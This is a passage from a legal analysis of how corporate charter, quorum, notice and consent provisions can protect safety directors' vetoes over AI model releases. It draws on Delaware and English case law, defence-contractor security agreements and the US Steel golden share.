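Few people can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private developer worth $500 billion, 2% would cost roughly $10 billion, assuming all shares had equal value. If the developer were listed, $2 million in shares would be enough. Members of the public cannot sue under this rule, because section 365 gives them no claim against the directors merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

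A nonprofit parent with a large stake would easily meet the threshold, while a trust holding a few special shares might not. A consent right avoids this problem because its holder would be enforcing the charter or a contract, not the duty to balance. A consent right can also protect the mission. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop its PBC status by an ordinary charter amendment, without the two-thirds vote it used to require, but a safety stakeholder with class consent over that amendment could block it.

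### The English comparison

Where a veto appears also matters in English law. A company's articles of association serve as both its charter and its bylaws. In *Quin & Axtens v Salmon* (1909), the articles let either of two managing directors block certain property decisions. One did so, and a simple majority of shareholders voted to go ahead anyway. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the veto because the shareholders had not changed the articles.

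Weighted votes can keep shareholders from removing the director who holds such a veto. English statute lets shareholders remove any director by a simple majority. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a brother and two sisters each held 100 of a family company's 300 shares. The company's articles tripled a director's votes on any proposal to remove that director. The sisters cast 200 votes to remove their brother, he cast 300 against, and the House of Lords upheld the result. The same device could protect a safety director, but only one who owns shares, because it multiplies the votes those shares carry.

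A safety stakeholder can also hold class rights. Unless the articles set another procedure, a company can change these rights only with the consent of holders of three-quarters of the class, so the owner of a single special share can veto changes to that share's rights. In *Cumbrian Newspapers* (1986), the High Court extended this protection to rights that the articles gave to one named shareholder.

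English law differs most from Delaware law on contracts. In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), a company and its shareholders had agreed not to issue new share capital unless everyone consented. The House of Lords held that the company could not sign away its statutory power to increase its capital, but that the shareholders could make binding promises about how they would vote. An English safety stakeholder should therefore get promises from the shareholders personally, and require anyone who buys their shares to make the same promise. The rule covers only powers that statute gives the company, such as changing its articles, so a company can still make an ordinary contract about when it will release a product.

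### Where each veto must appear

All but the last two rows of the table cover Delaware. A merger could also end each Delaware veto unless the veto's terms cover mergers.

| Form of veto | Document that must contain it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for a safety director | Charter | The board and stockholders, by charter amendment |
| Raised majority of directors | Charter or bylaws | If in the charter, the same raised majority plus the stockholders; if in the bylaws, the stockholders and often the board |
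| Named-director consent | Charter, or a contract with a stockholder | The board and stockholders by charter amendment, or the parties to the contract |
| Committee approval | Charter, if it is to bind the full board | The board and stockholders; the board alone if the power rests only on its own resolution |
| Class consent | Charter | The board and stockholders, but only with the class's approval |
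| Decision by an outside body | Charter, or a contract with a stockholder | The board and stockholders, or the parties to the contract |
| Contractual approval right | Contract with a current or prospective stockholder | The parties, or possibly a conflicting charter amendment |
| English class right | Articles | Usually holders of three-quarters of the class |
| English voting agreement | Contract among shareholders | The shareholders who signed it |

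## How quorum and attendance rules let a board act without a member

A valid veto is of little use if the board can act without its holder. A requirement for a named director's consent still applies when that director is absent, but many other board-level protections depend on the safety director attending. Rules on quorum, notice, committees and vacancies determine how easily the other directors can act without a safety director.

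### How few directors can bind a company

Under Section 141(b), in the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, a majority of the total number of directors is a quorum unless the charter or bylaws require more. The bylaws may lower the quorum to as little as one-third of the total, unless the charter forbids it. Once a quorum is present, a majority of the directors present can act for the whole board, unless the charter or bylaws require a larger vote.

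On the board of seven with two safety directors, the default quorum is four. If exactly four attend, three votes bind the company. The bylaws can set the quorum as low as three, since a third of seven is 2.33, and if only three attend, two votes are enough.

Low attendance matters most when the other five directors disagree. Suppose three of them want to release a model and two side with the safety directors. At a full meeting, the release fails four to three. If both safety directors and one of their allies are away, it passes three to one. With a quorum of three, the supporters could meet and approve the release by themselves.

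An absent director cannot send a substitute, because Delaware directors cannot vote by proxy, as Laster noted in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020). Directors can join by telephone, but this counts as attending, so a safety director who dials in only to protest may complete the quorum.

Extra votes also change the quorum, because if a charter gives some directors more than one vote, any reference in the statute to a majority of directors means a majority of the directors' votes. If the two safety directors have three votes each, as in the earlier example, the default quorum is six of the eleven votes, so the other five directors cannot hold a valid meeting unless a safety director joins them.

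### Directors present and directors in office

Many supermajority clauses state a percentage, and their effect depends heavily on what it is a percentage of. The table applies a 75% threshold to the same board, assuming the five other directors all attend and agree.

| Safety directors | Votes needed at 75% of directors present | Votes needed at 75% of directors in office | Can the five pass the resolution alone? |
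|---|---|---|---|
| Both attend | 6 | 6 | No |
| One attends | 5 | 6 | Only if the clause counts directors present |
| Both are absent | 4 | 6 | Only if the clause counts directors present |
| Both seats are vacant | 4 | 4 | Yes, under either clause |

Under a clause that counts directors present, two safety directors can block a resolution only by attending and withholding their votes. If the clause counts directors in office, they can also block it by staying away, but not after they have left the board. Counting all seven seats, filled or not, would keep the threshold at six votes, so the other five directors could pass no reserved matter until someone filled a safety seat.

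### Notice and attendance

Other directors can also try to hold a meeting without telling the safety director. Delaware courts treat this severely if the meeting is a special one, outside the board's regular schedule. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Company* (Duffy, 1972), the court had to decide who ran a public company after two factions had held competing meetings. At a meeting on December 13, 1971, Robert Schroder's faction removed its rival Steven Berg as chairman and installed its own officers. The bylaws required three days' notice to each director, and one had received none.

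Duffy, who then headed the Court of Chancery, held that everything done at the meeting was void. He rejected Schroder's argument that only a director who had not received notice could complain, because notice also protects the company and its stockholders, who should have the benefit of every director's judgment. An investor could therefore challenge a secret meeting that excluded a safety director, even if the director did not.

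Schroder's faction tried to ratify its decisions at another special meeting ten days later. Berg had refused two registered letters announcing it, and Duffy held that he could not avoid notice by refusing his mail. But Schroder had told Berg the day before the meeting that it would be postponed, so Berg stayed away. Duffy held that a faction may not use a trick to keep its opponents away, so these decisions failed as well.

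Directors have much less protection at regular meetings. Jacobs (2014) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* that directors need no notice of a regular meeting or its agenda unless the bylaws require it. Eldon Klaassen had founded Allegro, a software company, and was its chief executive and majority common stockholder. In October 2012 his four fellow directors agreed to replace him. They did not warn him because they feared what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. At the regular meeting on November 1, they asked him to leave the room, confirmed their plan, called him back and voted to replace him.

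OpenAI's board gave Altman no warning before dismissing him in November 2023. A safety director could also learn of a model release without warning, with no time to read the test results. A bylaw requiring advance notice of reserved matters, even at regular meetings, would prevent this.

A director can lose the right to object to improper notice of a meeting by attending it. According to Nolo's *Preparing a Notice for a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, most states' business laws let directors waive notice this way. Section 229 of the Delaware Code makes an exception for a director who attends only to object, at the start, that the meeting is unlawful. A safety director who hears of an irregular meeting at the last minute should therefore object before any business begins and ask the secretary to record the objection.

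### Decisions without a meeting

A Delaware board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. A director who doesn't respond therefore delays the decision, though the others can hold a meeting and proceed in that director's absence. Laster describes written consent as a tool for decisions on which everyone already agrees, because directors in Delaware are otherwise supposed to exchange views before deciding. A safety director who refuses to sign can therefore force a meeting but cannot control the vote.

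Changes in the board's membership weaken this protection. Only directors in office need to sign, if there are enough of them for a quorum, so a vacant safety seat cannot delay a consent. The statute also lets people sign before they join the board, and their consent can take effect up to 60 days later if they are directors by then. A company could remove a safety director, appoint a successor who had already signed and complete a unanimous consent the same day.

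Limited liability companies (LLCs) have the opposite default. Their managers can act by majority written consent without notice. Quimbee's *VGS, Inc. v. Castiel* summarises a 2000 case about an LLC with three managers. Castiel's companies owned 75% of the LLC, and he could appoint and remove two of the managers. He chose himself and Tom Quinn. Sahagen owned the other 25% and held the third seat. Sahagen persuaded Quinn to side with him, and the two merged the LLC into a new corporation without telling Castiel, which cut his companies' share to 37.5% and raised Sahagen's to 62.5%.

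The Court of Chancery held the merger invalid. The LLC's agreement allowed the two managers to sign without Castiel, but they breached their duty of loyalty to him by hiding the plan, because he could have removed Quinn if he had known. A safety stakeholder whose appointee changed sides would be in a similar position. The stakeholder should not rely heavily on the case, however, because Jacobs later limited the decision to its facts.

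### Decisions in another company

Will (2024) reached a different result in *Campus Eye Management Holdings, LLC v. DiDonato*, a dispute over an optometry business. Bruce DiDonato had sold 65% of the parent company to a private equity firm, but he kept one of the parent's three board seats and stayed on as manager of its subsidiary. The subsidiary's governing agreement required his involvement in any amendment. The firm's two board members tried to remove him by amending that agreement without him, and Will held the attempt invalid in January 2024.

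That same day, the two signed written consents at the parent company. They created a new subsidiary and merged it into the old one, under an agreement that abolished DiDonato's post. He had no notice. Will upheld the merger because the parent's agreement allowed its managers to act by majority consent, and the subsidiary's agreement did not mention amendments made through a merger. Unlike Castiel, DiDonato had no power to remove the other managers, so notice would not have helped him. In Will's view, DiDonato had not bargained for the right to stop a merger.

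A veto in a subsidiary therefore needs support in the parent. If a developer keeps its models in a subsidiary, the subsidiary's board may also be able to approve a release without the safety directors, who sit only on the parent's board. The parent's charter can prevent this by barring the parent from letting any subsidiary take a reserved action without the safety stakeholder's consent.

### Committees and conflicts of interest

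A board can also delegate a decision to a committee that has no safety director. In a Delaware company formed since July 1996, by default a majority of a quorum can create a committee, and it may consist of one person. Three directors at a meeting of four could give one colleague authority over model releases, unless the charter or bylaws prevented it.

A committee can still act without a safety director who has a seat on it. By default, it can delegate its powers to a subcommittee of one or more of its members. Its quorum is also based on the number of members then serving, so vacancies lower it. If a safety director boycotts a committee meeting, the bylaws may let the members who attend appoint another director to fill in. A consent right should therefore cover decisions by the board and by any committee or subcommittee.

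Colleagues may ask a safety director to step aside because of a conflict of interest. Section 144 protects certain deals between a company and a director, or an organisation in which the director has a role, if a majority of the disinterested directors knows the facts and approves the deal. Their approval is enough even if there are too few of them for a quorum. If a developer wanted to fund a research institute that a safety director ran, the other directors could approve the grant by themselves.

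A safety director's strong views about a model do not create a conflict under section 144. But a company's own conflict policy may be broader, and may let a majority of the board decide who has a conflict. The majority could then suspend a safety director's veto whenever they objected to how the director might use it. A policy that gives that decision to an independent lawyer would be safer.

### Empty seats and extra seats

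The full board's quorum depends on the total number of seats, including vacant ones. In *Applied Energetics*, George Farley, the only remaining director on a three-seat board, issued himself 25 million shares and approved a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster held both decisions invalid because the quorum was two, and Farley could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent alone. Laster also recounts the *Belle Isle* case, in which stockholders enlarged a board from seven seats to ten but nobody filled the new ones. Four directors later issued 75,000 shares. The share issue was invalid because four directors were a quorum for seven seats but not for ten.

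This rule does little for a safety stakeholder whose two seats on a seven-seat board are empty. The other five directors still have a quorum and can pass an ordinary resolution with three votes. Directors in office can also usually fill vacancies, even if too few remain for a quorum. But for seats that a class of shareholders elects, section 223 by default gives this power to the remaining directors elected by that class, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If both safety directors left at once, the safety stakeholder would need to elect replacements itself.

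Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.* (2021) shows that delay in filling a board seat can harm the investor entitled to fill it. QLess, a queue-management software company, had a five-member board. One investor's director resigned in September 2019. The investor could have elected a successor directly, but after mistaken advice from the company's lawyer, it left the appointment to the next board meeting, on November 15. The independent director resigned the day before that meeting.

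The founder, Alex Bäcker, and his father now held two of the three occupied seats. At the meeting they dismissed the chief executive and gave Alex the job. They also added a sixth seat, appointed an ally to the board and changed the bylaws to make three directors a quorum. Alex, his father and their ally could then meet without any investor's director.

New seats can be hard to remove. During a truce in late December 1971, the directors of Scotten, Dillon enlarged the board from nine to twelve and filled the three new seats at the same meeting. Schroder later argued that the change was conditional on a settlement that had fallen through. Duffy upheld the larger board, partly because the bylaws let directors add seats between annual meetings but not abolish them. Directors can't enlarge the board this way if the charter fixes the number of seats, because changing the number requires a charter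 amendment.

### Staying away as a veto

Staying away can help a safety director if the board has no quorum without them. The Bäckers needed a third director for a quorum at their meeting, and the only one left was Jeff Anderson, an investor's representative. QLess's lawyer had warned them that Anderson would not join unless they first signed resolutions that included a board seat for the chief executive. They didn't sign, but Anderson attended anyway. He expected that a stockholders' agreement would require them to fill the other investor's seat before any other business, giving each side two votes.

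The Court of Chancery found that Alex had misled Anderson by appearing to support the chief executive's appointment to the board. It therefore invalidated the Bäckers' actions, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. The trial court thought secret planning alone would have been a weaker ground for intervening. Montgomery-Reeves added that a deceptive omission can be enough, even without a lie. Anderson would still have been safer staying away, because he could then have stopped the meeting without a lawsuit.

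A safety stakeholder could make this power permanent by requiring a quorum to include at least one safety director. Joint venture agreements often require a director from each side, and some American national security agreements require a government-approved security director. Section 141(b) mentions requiring a greater number of directors, not particular directors, so such a rule is safer in the charter than in the bylaws.

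A safety director who stayed away to prevent a release would also block all other board business, including approving a budget, hiring a chief executive or ordering the withdrawal of a dangerous model. A long boycott could breach the director's duties and lead to a lawsuit. The boycott may also fail in a crisis, because section 110 of the Delaware Code permits emergency bylaws under which whoever attends is a quorum.

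Companies usually deal with boycotts through an adjournment clause. If a quorum is not present within, say, half an hour, the meeting moves to the same time the following week, and the directors who attend then count as a quorum. A safety director who stayed away could delay a release by only a week. In Delaware the one-third minimum still applies, so three of the seven would have to attend the second meeting, but two of them could approve the release.

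The clause therefore defeats a veto exercised by staying away, unless it exempts reserved matters. If it does, the second meeting could approve the budget but not the release. Named-director consent achieves the same result more simply, since the safety director can refuse a release without blocking the board's other work.

English courts distinguish between a quorum rule that happens to give someone a veto and one that the parties intended as a veto. In *Re El Sombrero* (1958), one shareholder owned 90% of a company, and its two directors owned 5% each. Shareholders' meetings needed a quorum of two members, so the directors stayed away to avoid being removed. The High Court ordered a meeting with a quorum of one, because the quorum rule did not entitle the minority to prevent meetings indefinitely.

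In *Harman v BML Group* (1994), a shareholders' agreement provided that no shareholders' meeting had a quorum without the holder of a particular class of shares or his proxy. Other shareholders asked the court to order a meeting without him. The Court of Appeal refused because the parties had agreed on the rule to protect him, and the court's power to order meetings did not let it override a class right. Both cases concern shareholders' meetings, and the English statute gives courts no matching power over board meetings. They still suggest that a safety stakeholder should state in the articles that a special quorum is a right of its class.

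### Void and voidable decisions

A director wrongly excluded from a board decision must find out whether that decision is void or only voidable. The difference mattered in the Moelis litigation because a challenge to a voidable act can come too late. The director's own behaviour can also defeat such a challenge.

Klaassen lost his case because of what he did after his dismissal. His colleagues had given him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer to the meeting, but Jacobs held that deception could at most make the dismissal voidable, so Klaassen could lose his right to challenge it by accepting it. After the meeting he helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting contract and joined a committee that considered the new chief executive's pay. He waited seven months to sue. Jacobs held that this conduct amounted to accepting his removal, whatever he privately thought. A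 safety director who means to challenge a decision should therefore object in writing at once and avoid helping to carry it out.

Jacobs also overruled earlier cases to the extent that they treated decisions obtained by deception as void. Duffy had used the word "void" for the meeting Berg missed because of Schroder's false assurance. A court would probably now call the same decisions voidable.

Breaching a written notice rule has more serious consequences. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Effect Of Notice Bylaw Violation* reports a 2017 decision that a vote in breach of a notice bylaw is void, so the director's later conduct cannot make it valid. The Delaware Supreme Court had declined in *Klaassen* to approve or reject that rule. Safety stakeholders still have good reason to put notice requirements in the charter or bylaws rather than in an informal board policy.

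A court may validate an invalid decision under section 205 of the Delaware Code if the company had the power to make it but the wrong people authorised it. Laster held that the court could consider validating Farley's shares and salary on this basis. A judgment would do little about a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, were already public, so a safety director would need a court order before the release.

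### Clauses that close the gaps

The clauses below would protect two safety directors on a board of seven. They belong in the charter, so that the other directors cannot delete them on their own.

| Way round the safety directors | Clause that closes it | What it costs in delay or deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Low quorum | At least four directors for any meeting, including one safety director for reserved matters | Reserved matters wait while both safety directors are absent |
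| Percentage of directors present | A safety director's consent, or 75% of all seats | If both safety seats are empty, no reserved matter can pass |
| Short notice, or waiver by attending | Ten days' notice and full papers for reserved matters at every meeting, with waiver only in writing | Urgent funding or a release takes at least ten days unless the safety directors waive notice |
| Written consent | Unanimous consent in every group company, including LLCs | One unreachable director forces a meeting |
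| Committee or subcommittee | No delegation of reserved matters without a safety director's consent | The full board has more to decide |
| Vacant safety seat | Only the safety stakeholder fills it, and reserved matters wait up to 30 days | Each departure can cause a month's delay, and a slow stakeholder loses its block after that |
| Larger board | A fixed number of seats, with class consent to any change | A new investor may not get a seat |
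| Recusal | An independent lawyer decides on conflicts, and the other safety director's consent is enough | If both have conflicts, the matter waits for the safety stakeholder itself |
| Decision in a subsidiary | The same consent right over every subsidiary, including mergers | Some subsidiary business must go to the parent's board |
| Adjourned meeting | A reduced quorum for ordinary business only | A reserved matter can remain blocked indefinitely |

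A short list of reserved matters limits these drawbacks, because the board can then continue its ordinary work during a dispute. The charter should also waive the attendance requirement for any decision to pause, restrict or withdraw a model. Otherwise a missing safety director could delay precautions that the safety stakeholder wants.

Funding is harder to exempt because a new investor may demand changes that weaken the safety stakeholder. But section 226 of the Delaware Code allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian if the directors are so divided that the company faces irreparable harm and the stockholders cannot resolve the dispute. The safety stakeholder would then have to persuade the custodian, an outsider whose main task would be to keep the company running.

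## How joint venture agreements draft consent rights

Safety directors need precise wording to protect them from low quorums, surprise meetings and vacant board seats, and joint venture lawyers have long experience of writing it. A joint venture is usually a formal collaboration between two or more businesses, short of a merger, through a new company or a contract (Kurtin Law, *An International Joint Venture Agreement Checklist*, 2022). The partners are often competitors (Sanga, *A Theory of Corporate Joint Ventures*, 2018), so each has reason to want a say over decisions that could favour the other.

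The US government negotiates similar agreements with defence contractors that have foreign owners. The owner wants to protect its investment, while the Department of Defense wants to keep military secrets from the owner. So the department makes the contractor appoint American directors it has approved. In *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, Verstein (2018) likens the result to a joint venture between the government and the investor.

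Contractors have included some of these agreements in public filings, and the contract database Law Insider reproduces them. Its *Special Security Agreement* (2007) covers SFA, a Maryland company whose ultimate owner was in Luxembourg. Its *Security Control Agreement* (2016) covers SSL MDA Holdings, a Delaware company with a Canadian parent.

### The list and its thresholds

Joint ventures commonly sort decisions into three levels. Gibson Dunn's *Joint Venture Governance Best Practices for JV Board Directors and Dealmakers* (2022) separates reserved shareholder matters, board matters and delegations to management. Under a World Bank checklist, partners identify which decisions the shareholders will make themselves and which will need a supermajority of shareholders or directors. Partners usually record these choices in a schedule of reserved matters.

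The 2016 agreement lists the consent rights that the Canadian parent could keep without endangering secrets, though it did not itself create any. The table pairs most of these rights with decisions that a safety stakeholder might want to control. The dollar thresholds apply only outside the normal course of business.

| Decision | When the parent could insist on consent | Comparable decision at an AI developer |
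|---|---|---|
| Merger, reorganisation or dissolution | Always | Merger or change of mission |
| Purchase of another business | Always | Purchase of a rival developer |
| Sale of assets | Above $5 million | Sale or licence of a model's weights |
| Borrowing | Above $5 million | Long-term contracts for computing power |
| Capital spending | Above $5 million | A training run above a stated size |
| Unclassified contracts | Above $25 million | Supply of a model to an army or police force |
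| Change to the rights of its shares | Always | Change to the safety stakeholder's own rights |

The exception for normal business spares the parent from approving routine purchases, but the parties may disagree about what is routine. The drafters took the definition from a "Signing Authority Matrix" that the parent had approved, so the company could not widen the exception by itself. Similarly, if a veto at an AI developer applies to models above a certain risk level in its safety policy, managers who can rewrite the levels can exempt a model from the veto. The clause should refer to a version of the policy that the safety stakeholder has approved.

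Managers can also stay under a threshold by splitting a transaction. If purchases over $5 million need consent, they can avoid it by splitting a $9 million purchase into two $4.5 million contracts, unless the clause adds related contracts together. A developer could do something similar by releasing a series of small updates, none of which makes a model much riskier than the one before. Comparing each update with the last version the safety stakeholder approved would prevent this.

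Economics gives some support for keeping the list of consent matters short. *When Should Control Be Shared?* argues that contractual vetoes are better than supermajority voting because they can be limited to particular decisions. Where managers' interests already favour an efficient decision, supermajority voting can cause deadlock, and the best contract gives nobody a veto. The argument concerns efficiency rather than safety, but the reasoning carries over. A safety stakeholder gains little from a veto over office leases, and having one would give its colleagues another reason to try to bypass it.

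### Consent from a partner or from its director

Under the 2007 agreement, the board needed written approval from its parent, as a shareholder, before it could merge the company, file for bankruptcy, or buy or sell assets outside the ordinary course. Shareholder approval works well for decisions that an outsider can judge from a few documents, such as a merger. Decisions that depend on test results and long technical discussion are better handled at board level, where a safety director can question the people who ran the tests.

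Some joint ventures combine member-level and board-level consent. In one agreement on CapEdge, a database of company filings, each member appoints one representative to a management committee. Unlike a Delaware director, the representative can speak directly for the member and bind it. All the representatives must agree on the choice of accounting firm.

The agreement also has to cover subsidiaries. Under the 2007 agreement, every company that SFA controlled had to follow the rules on secrecy and visits, but the quorum rule and the parent's consent rights did not extend to those companies. The 2016 agreement applied all its provisions to present and future subsidiaries, and each new subsidiary had to sign a document accepting the security measures. Under both agreements, the restrictions on a subsidiary ended when the company sold it. A developer with the same clause could move a model into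 a subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary, so the safety stakeholder would also need a veto over the sale.

Consent rights are of little use without information. Gibson Dunn lists information rights and audits by the board and shareholders as elements of joint venture governance. Under the 2016 agreement, at least two of the government-approved directors sat on the Canadian parent's board and the others could attend its meetings, so they could all follow the owner's plans. The owner's own directors had much less access. Verstein points out that they may not see classified information even when it is crucial to the risks of the business. A safety director would have the same problem if managers could exclude them from discussions about trade secrets.

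### Deadlines, silence and emergencies

Agreements often set a deadline for a response and state whether silence counts as approval ("deemed consent") or refusal ("deemed refusal"). Law Insider's *Joint Venture Agreement*, for example, defines an approved budget to include one that the management committee is "deemed to have" approved. A venture with such a term can keep paying its bills when a partner does not reply.

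The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises foreign-owned contractors, uses both defaults in its model *Proxy Agreement*. The foreign owner gives its votes to at least three approved Americans, called proxy holders. When one leaves, the others nominate a successor, and the owner has 20 days to veto the nominee, after which its silence counts as acceptance. If the owner vetoes three nominees in a row, the third still takes the seat once the agency approves, unless the owner appeals with reasonable cause.

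By contrast, the proxy holders need the owner's express written approval to sell the business, merge it or file for bankruptcy, and any such act without approval is "void and without effect". The owner's silence therefore counts as consent to filling an empty seat, but not to selling the company. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to undo as a sale, so treating silence as refusal suits it better. The limit on repeated vetoes would be dangerous here, because a developer could submit three barely different versions of a model and release the third.

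Emergency exceptions need equally careful drafting. In both the 2007 and 2016 agreements, the owner could normally remove a government-approved director only after the agency had stated in writing that it did not object and had approved a successor. But the owner could remove the director at once, with only notice to the agency, if this was "deemed necessary" to prevent "actual or possible damage" to the company. Neither agreement specified who had to deem it necessary. Almost any serious boardroom dispute could damage a company, so the owner could use the exception to routinely bypass the agency's approval.

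Many consent rights are also temporary. DCSA's standard agreements with foreign-controlled contractors expire after five years, according to its *Mitigation Agreements*. A change of ownership can bring new terms sooner. The group behind the 2007 agreement owned about 88% of its American business until it listed the shares in November 2009, and Law Insider's *Security Control Agreement* (2010) records a different kind of agreement from September 2010.

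In a commercial venture, a partner's veto often ends when its shareholding drops below a stated level, because it then has less money at risk. This makes little sense for a safety stakeholder, whose concern does not shrink with its stake. Suppose the veto ends below 10% and the stakeholder owns 12%. If the company sells new shares to other investors and those shares make up a fifth of the new total, the stake falls to 9.6% and the veto ends. It might be better for the veto to end when a law gives a regulator the same power to stop releases.

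### Attendance clauses

Two-sided quorums, common in joint ventures, also appear in some of the government's agreements with contractors. The federal regulation on foreign-owned contractors, 32 CFR 117.11 in the online edition eCFR, sets no quorum in its provisions on the agreements, the directors or the security committee. The quorum rules come from the individual agreements, and they differ in whom they protect. (A majority of the members can always prevent a quorum, whichever side they are on.)

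| Agreement | Quorum | Smaller group that can stop a meeting by staying away |
|---|---|---|
| Special Security Agreement, 2007 | A majority of directors, including one for the owner and one outside director approved by the government | All the owner's directors, or all the outside directors |
| Security Control Agreement, 2016 | A majority of directors, including one outside director | All the outside directors |
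| Model Proxy Agreement | A majority of the proxy holders, in person or by written proxy | None |

Under the two-sided quorum of 2007, the foreign owner's directors could have held up a budget by not attending board meetings. They could not have held up security work, because a separate Government Security Committee handled it. The owner's directors could not join that committee, and it needed only a majority of its own members for a quorum. A developer could copy this arrangement by giving a safety committee its own quorum, so that the committee could still meet if directors boycotted the main board.

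Under the 2016 agreement, if the board had an even number of directors and all of them had to attend to make a quorum, the chair had a deciding vote in a tie and normally could not be one of the owner's directors.

Alternates and proxies allow a meeting to go ahead when someone is away. Under the agreement on CapEdge, each member can appoint a temporary alternate on reasonable notice to the others. Delaware directors cannot send substitutes, so alternates are more useful on a contractual committee, or in an English company whose articles allow them. Under DCSA's model agreement, proxy holders can vote by written proxy, but only through another proxy holder. They also promise to attend at least half of the official meetings each year unless they have good cause, which discourages boycotts without lowering the quorum.

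If an agreement allows a smaller quorum at an adjourned meeting, it can bar that meeting from deciding reserved matters and limit it to the original agenda. The agenda limit prevents the directors who attend from adding a decision that the absent partner did not expect.

### The deadlock ladder

Vetoes can deadlock a venture, so many agreements provide a series of increasingly drastic steps for resolving disputes. The directors first refer the dispute to the partners' chief executives, who might have 30 days to settle it. A mediator then tries to broker a compromise but cannot impose one. An independent expert may give a binding answer to a factual question, such as the value of an asset. If the dispute continues, one partner buys out the other, or the partners dissolve the venture and divide what is left.

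A faster method is to give the chair a casting vote, which the World Bank checklist lists as an option. But this lets the side that chooses the chair settle every deadlock. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), a study of ventures with two equal partners, reports that most companies would rather hold the majority, because they believe it gives them more control and quicker decisions.

The early steps of a deadlock procedure could work well for a safety dispute. Trustees and a chief executive might agree to release a model to fewer customers, and a mediator might suggest extra monitoring. A technical expert could decide whether the model had reached an agreed risk level. Whether the public should bear that risk is a question of values, however, so managers should not be able to appeal a safety director's decision on it to the expert.

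Commercial and safety interests diverge over buy-outs. In one common version, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Suppose each half of a venture is worth $50 billion and one partner names $30 billion. A rich partner would buy the other half at that price, so the first partner has good reason to name a fair one. A nonprofit that cannot raise $30 billion has to sell its shares, losing $20 billion in value and its veto.

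Even a fair price would not solve the problem. Money compensates a commercial partner for the profits it gives up, but a safety stakeholder holds its veto for the benefit of people who receive none of the payment. The stakeholder might do some good by spending the proceeds on safety research, but it could no longer stop this company from releasing a model. Dissolution is not much safer, since whoever winds up the company may sell the models to the highest bidder.

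If the parties dispute a release, the escalation process should end with an expert, and the model should stay unreleased if they still disagree. The managers could change the model and apply for consent again.

### Security directors in defence contractors

The government's requirements grow with the foreign owner's power. Under 32 CFR 117.11, a contractor may need only one outside director if a foreign investor can appoint a director but does not control the company. If the investor has control, a Special Security Agreement may be enough. DCSA says a board under such an agreement typically has three outside directors, one or two American officers with security clearance, and one or two directors for the owner. BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers* says the British company's American arm operates under this type of agreement. The strictest arrangements, such as proxy agreements, take away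 nearly all the owner's votes.

Outside directors must be resident American citizens with security clearance and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Verstein counted 393 companies that provided for such directors, most of which gave them a majority on the board.

Both published agreements required the outside directors to serve the company's best interests in a way "consistent with the national security concerns of the United States". Verstein also obtained an internal template from 2015 that put the national interest first and purported to override directors' duties under state law, though a government negotiator said the "real" template was on the negotiator's own computer. A private safety stakeholder cannot override directors' state-law duties by contract. The nearest substitute for such an override is public benefit corporation status.

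These directors seem very secure in practice, despite the wide emergency exception. A former senior official told Verstein that there had been no removals in five years, and thought the agency would probably accept one if a director never came to meetings. The owner has a strong reason not to test the exception, because the government can withdraw the company's clearance, and the company would then lose its classified contracts. Few safety stakeholders can make a comparable threat, so copying the clause would not by itself give a safety director the same security.

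Another government rule would transfer more easily to AI developers. Each contractor has a facility security officer, an employee who manages the daily work of protecting secrets. Managers choose this officer, but the chair of the security committee, an outside director, must approve the appointment and any replacement. A similar rule would stop a developer's chief executive from dismissing its safety lead before any safety director heard about it.

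The government treats vetoes as a form of control. A foreign minority investor may face stricter terms if it can veto board decisions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A foreign safety body with a veto could therefore cause difficulties for an American developer with classified contracts, even if it owned very few shares.

### The US Steel golden share

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel for nearly $15 billion. In return for approving the deal, the US government received a "golden share", a single share with powers far beyond its financial value. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, close factories or reincorporate overseas (Fortune, 2025). According to Newsio (2025), consent is also needed to delay $10.8 billion of promised investment or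 buy American competitors.

Some items have expiry dates. The protection for the Granite City Works plant runs through 2027, and a restriction on cutting base salaries runs through 2030. The share itself does not expire, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025) calls the veto perpetual. A safety stakeholder could likewise accept an early expiry date for a rule that technology will soon make obsolete, such as a size limit on training runs, while keeping a permanent veto over changes of mission.

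The veto is in US Steel's charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes it as covering anything the company does "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". This wording stops the company from using a merger to avoid the veto, a method that has defeated other class rights in Delaware. Consent must also be in writing, so an official who does not reply has not agreed.

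The choice of who holds the consent right is much stranger. While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires his consent, by name, or that of a person he designates. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as Spotlight PA (2025) reports. The head of the steelworkers' union objected that Trump had gained "a startling degree of personal power" over a company. A safety veto tied to one trusted founder would be open to the same objection and would need a successor. Naming a trust or an office as the holder avoids both problems.

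The government can also appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global. Trump first formally invoked the golden share in November 2025, to make two appointments (Miller, 2025, *Trump makes golden share appointments to U.S. Steel*). His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights. A safety trust with a handful of part-time trustees would also need to delegate the work of reading and answering a company's requests.

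### A clause for releasing a model

The draft clause below applies these lessons to releasing a model above a stated risk level. It assumes a board of seven with two safety directors, a charter that contains the clause, and a safety policy that ranks models from level 1 to 4.

| Element | Draft in plain words | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Neither the company nor a subsidiary may release a model at level 3 or above unless a safety director votes for it. The levels are those in the last policy that the safety stakeholder approved. | Managers could rewrite the levels, or release the model through a subsidiary. |
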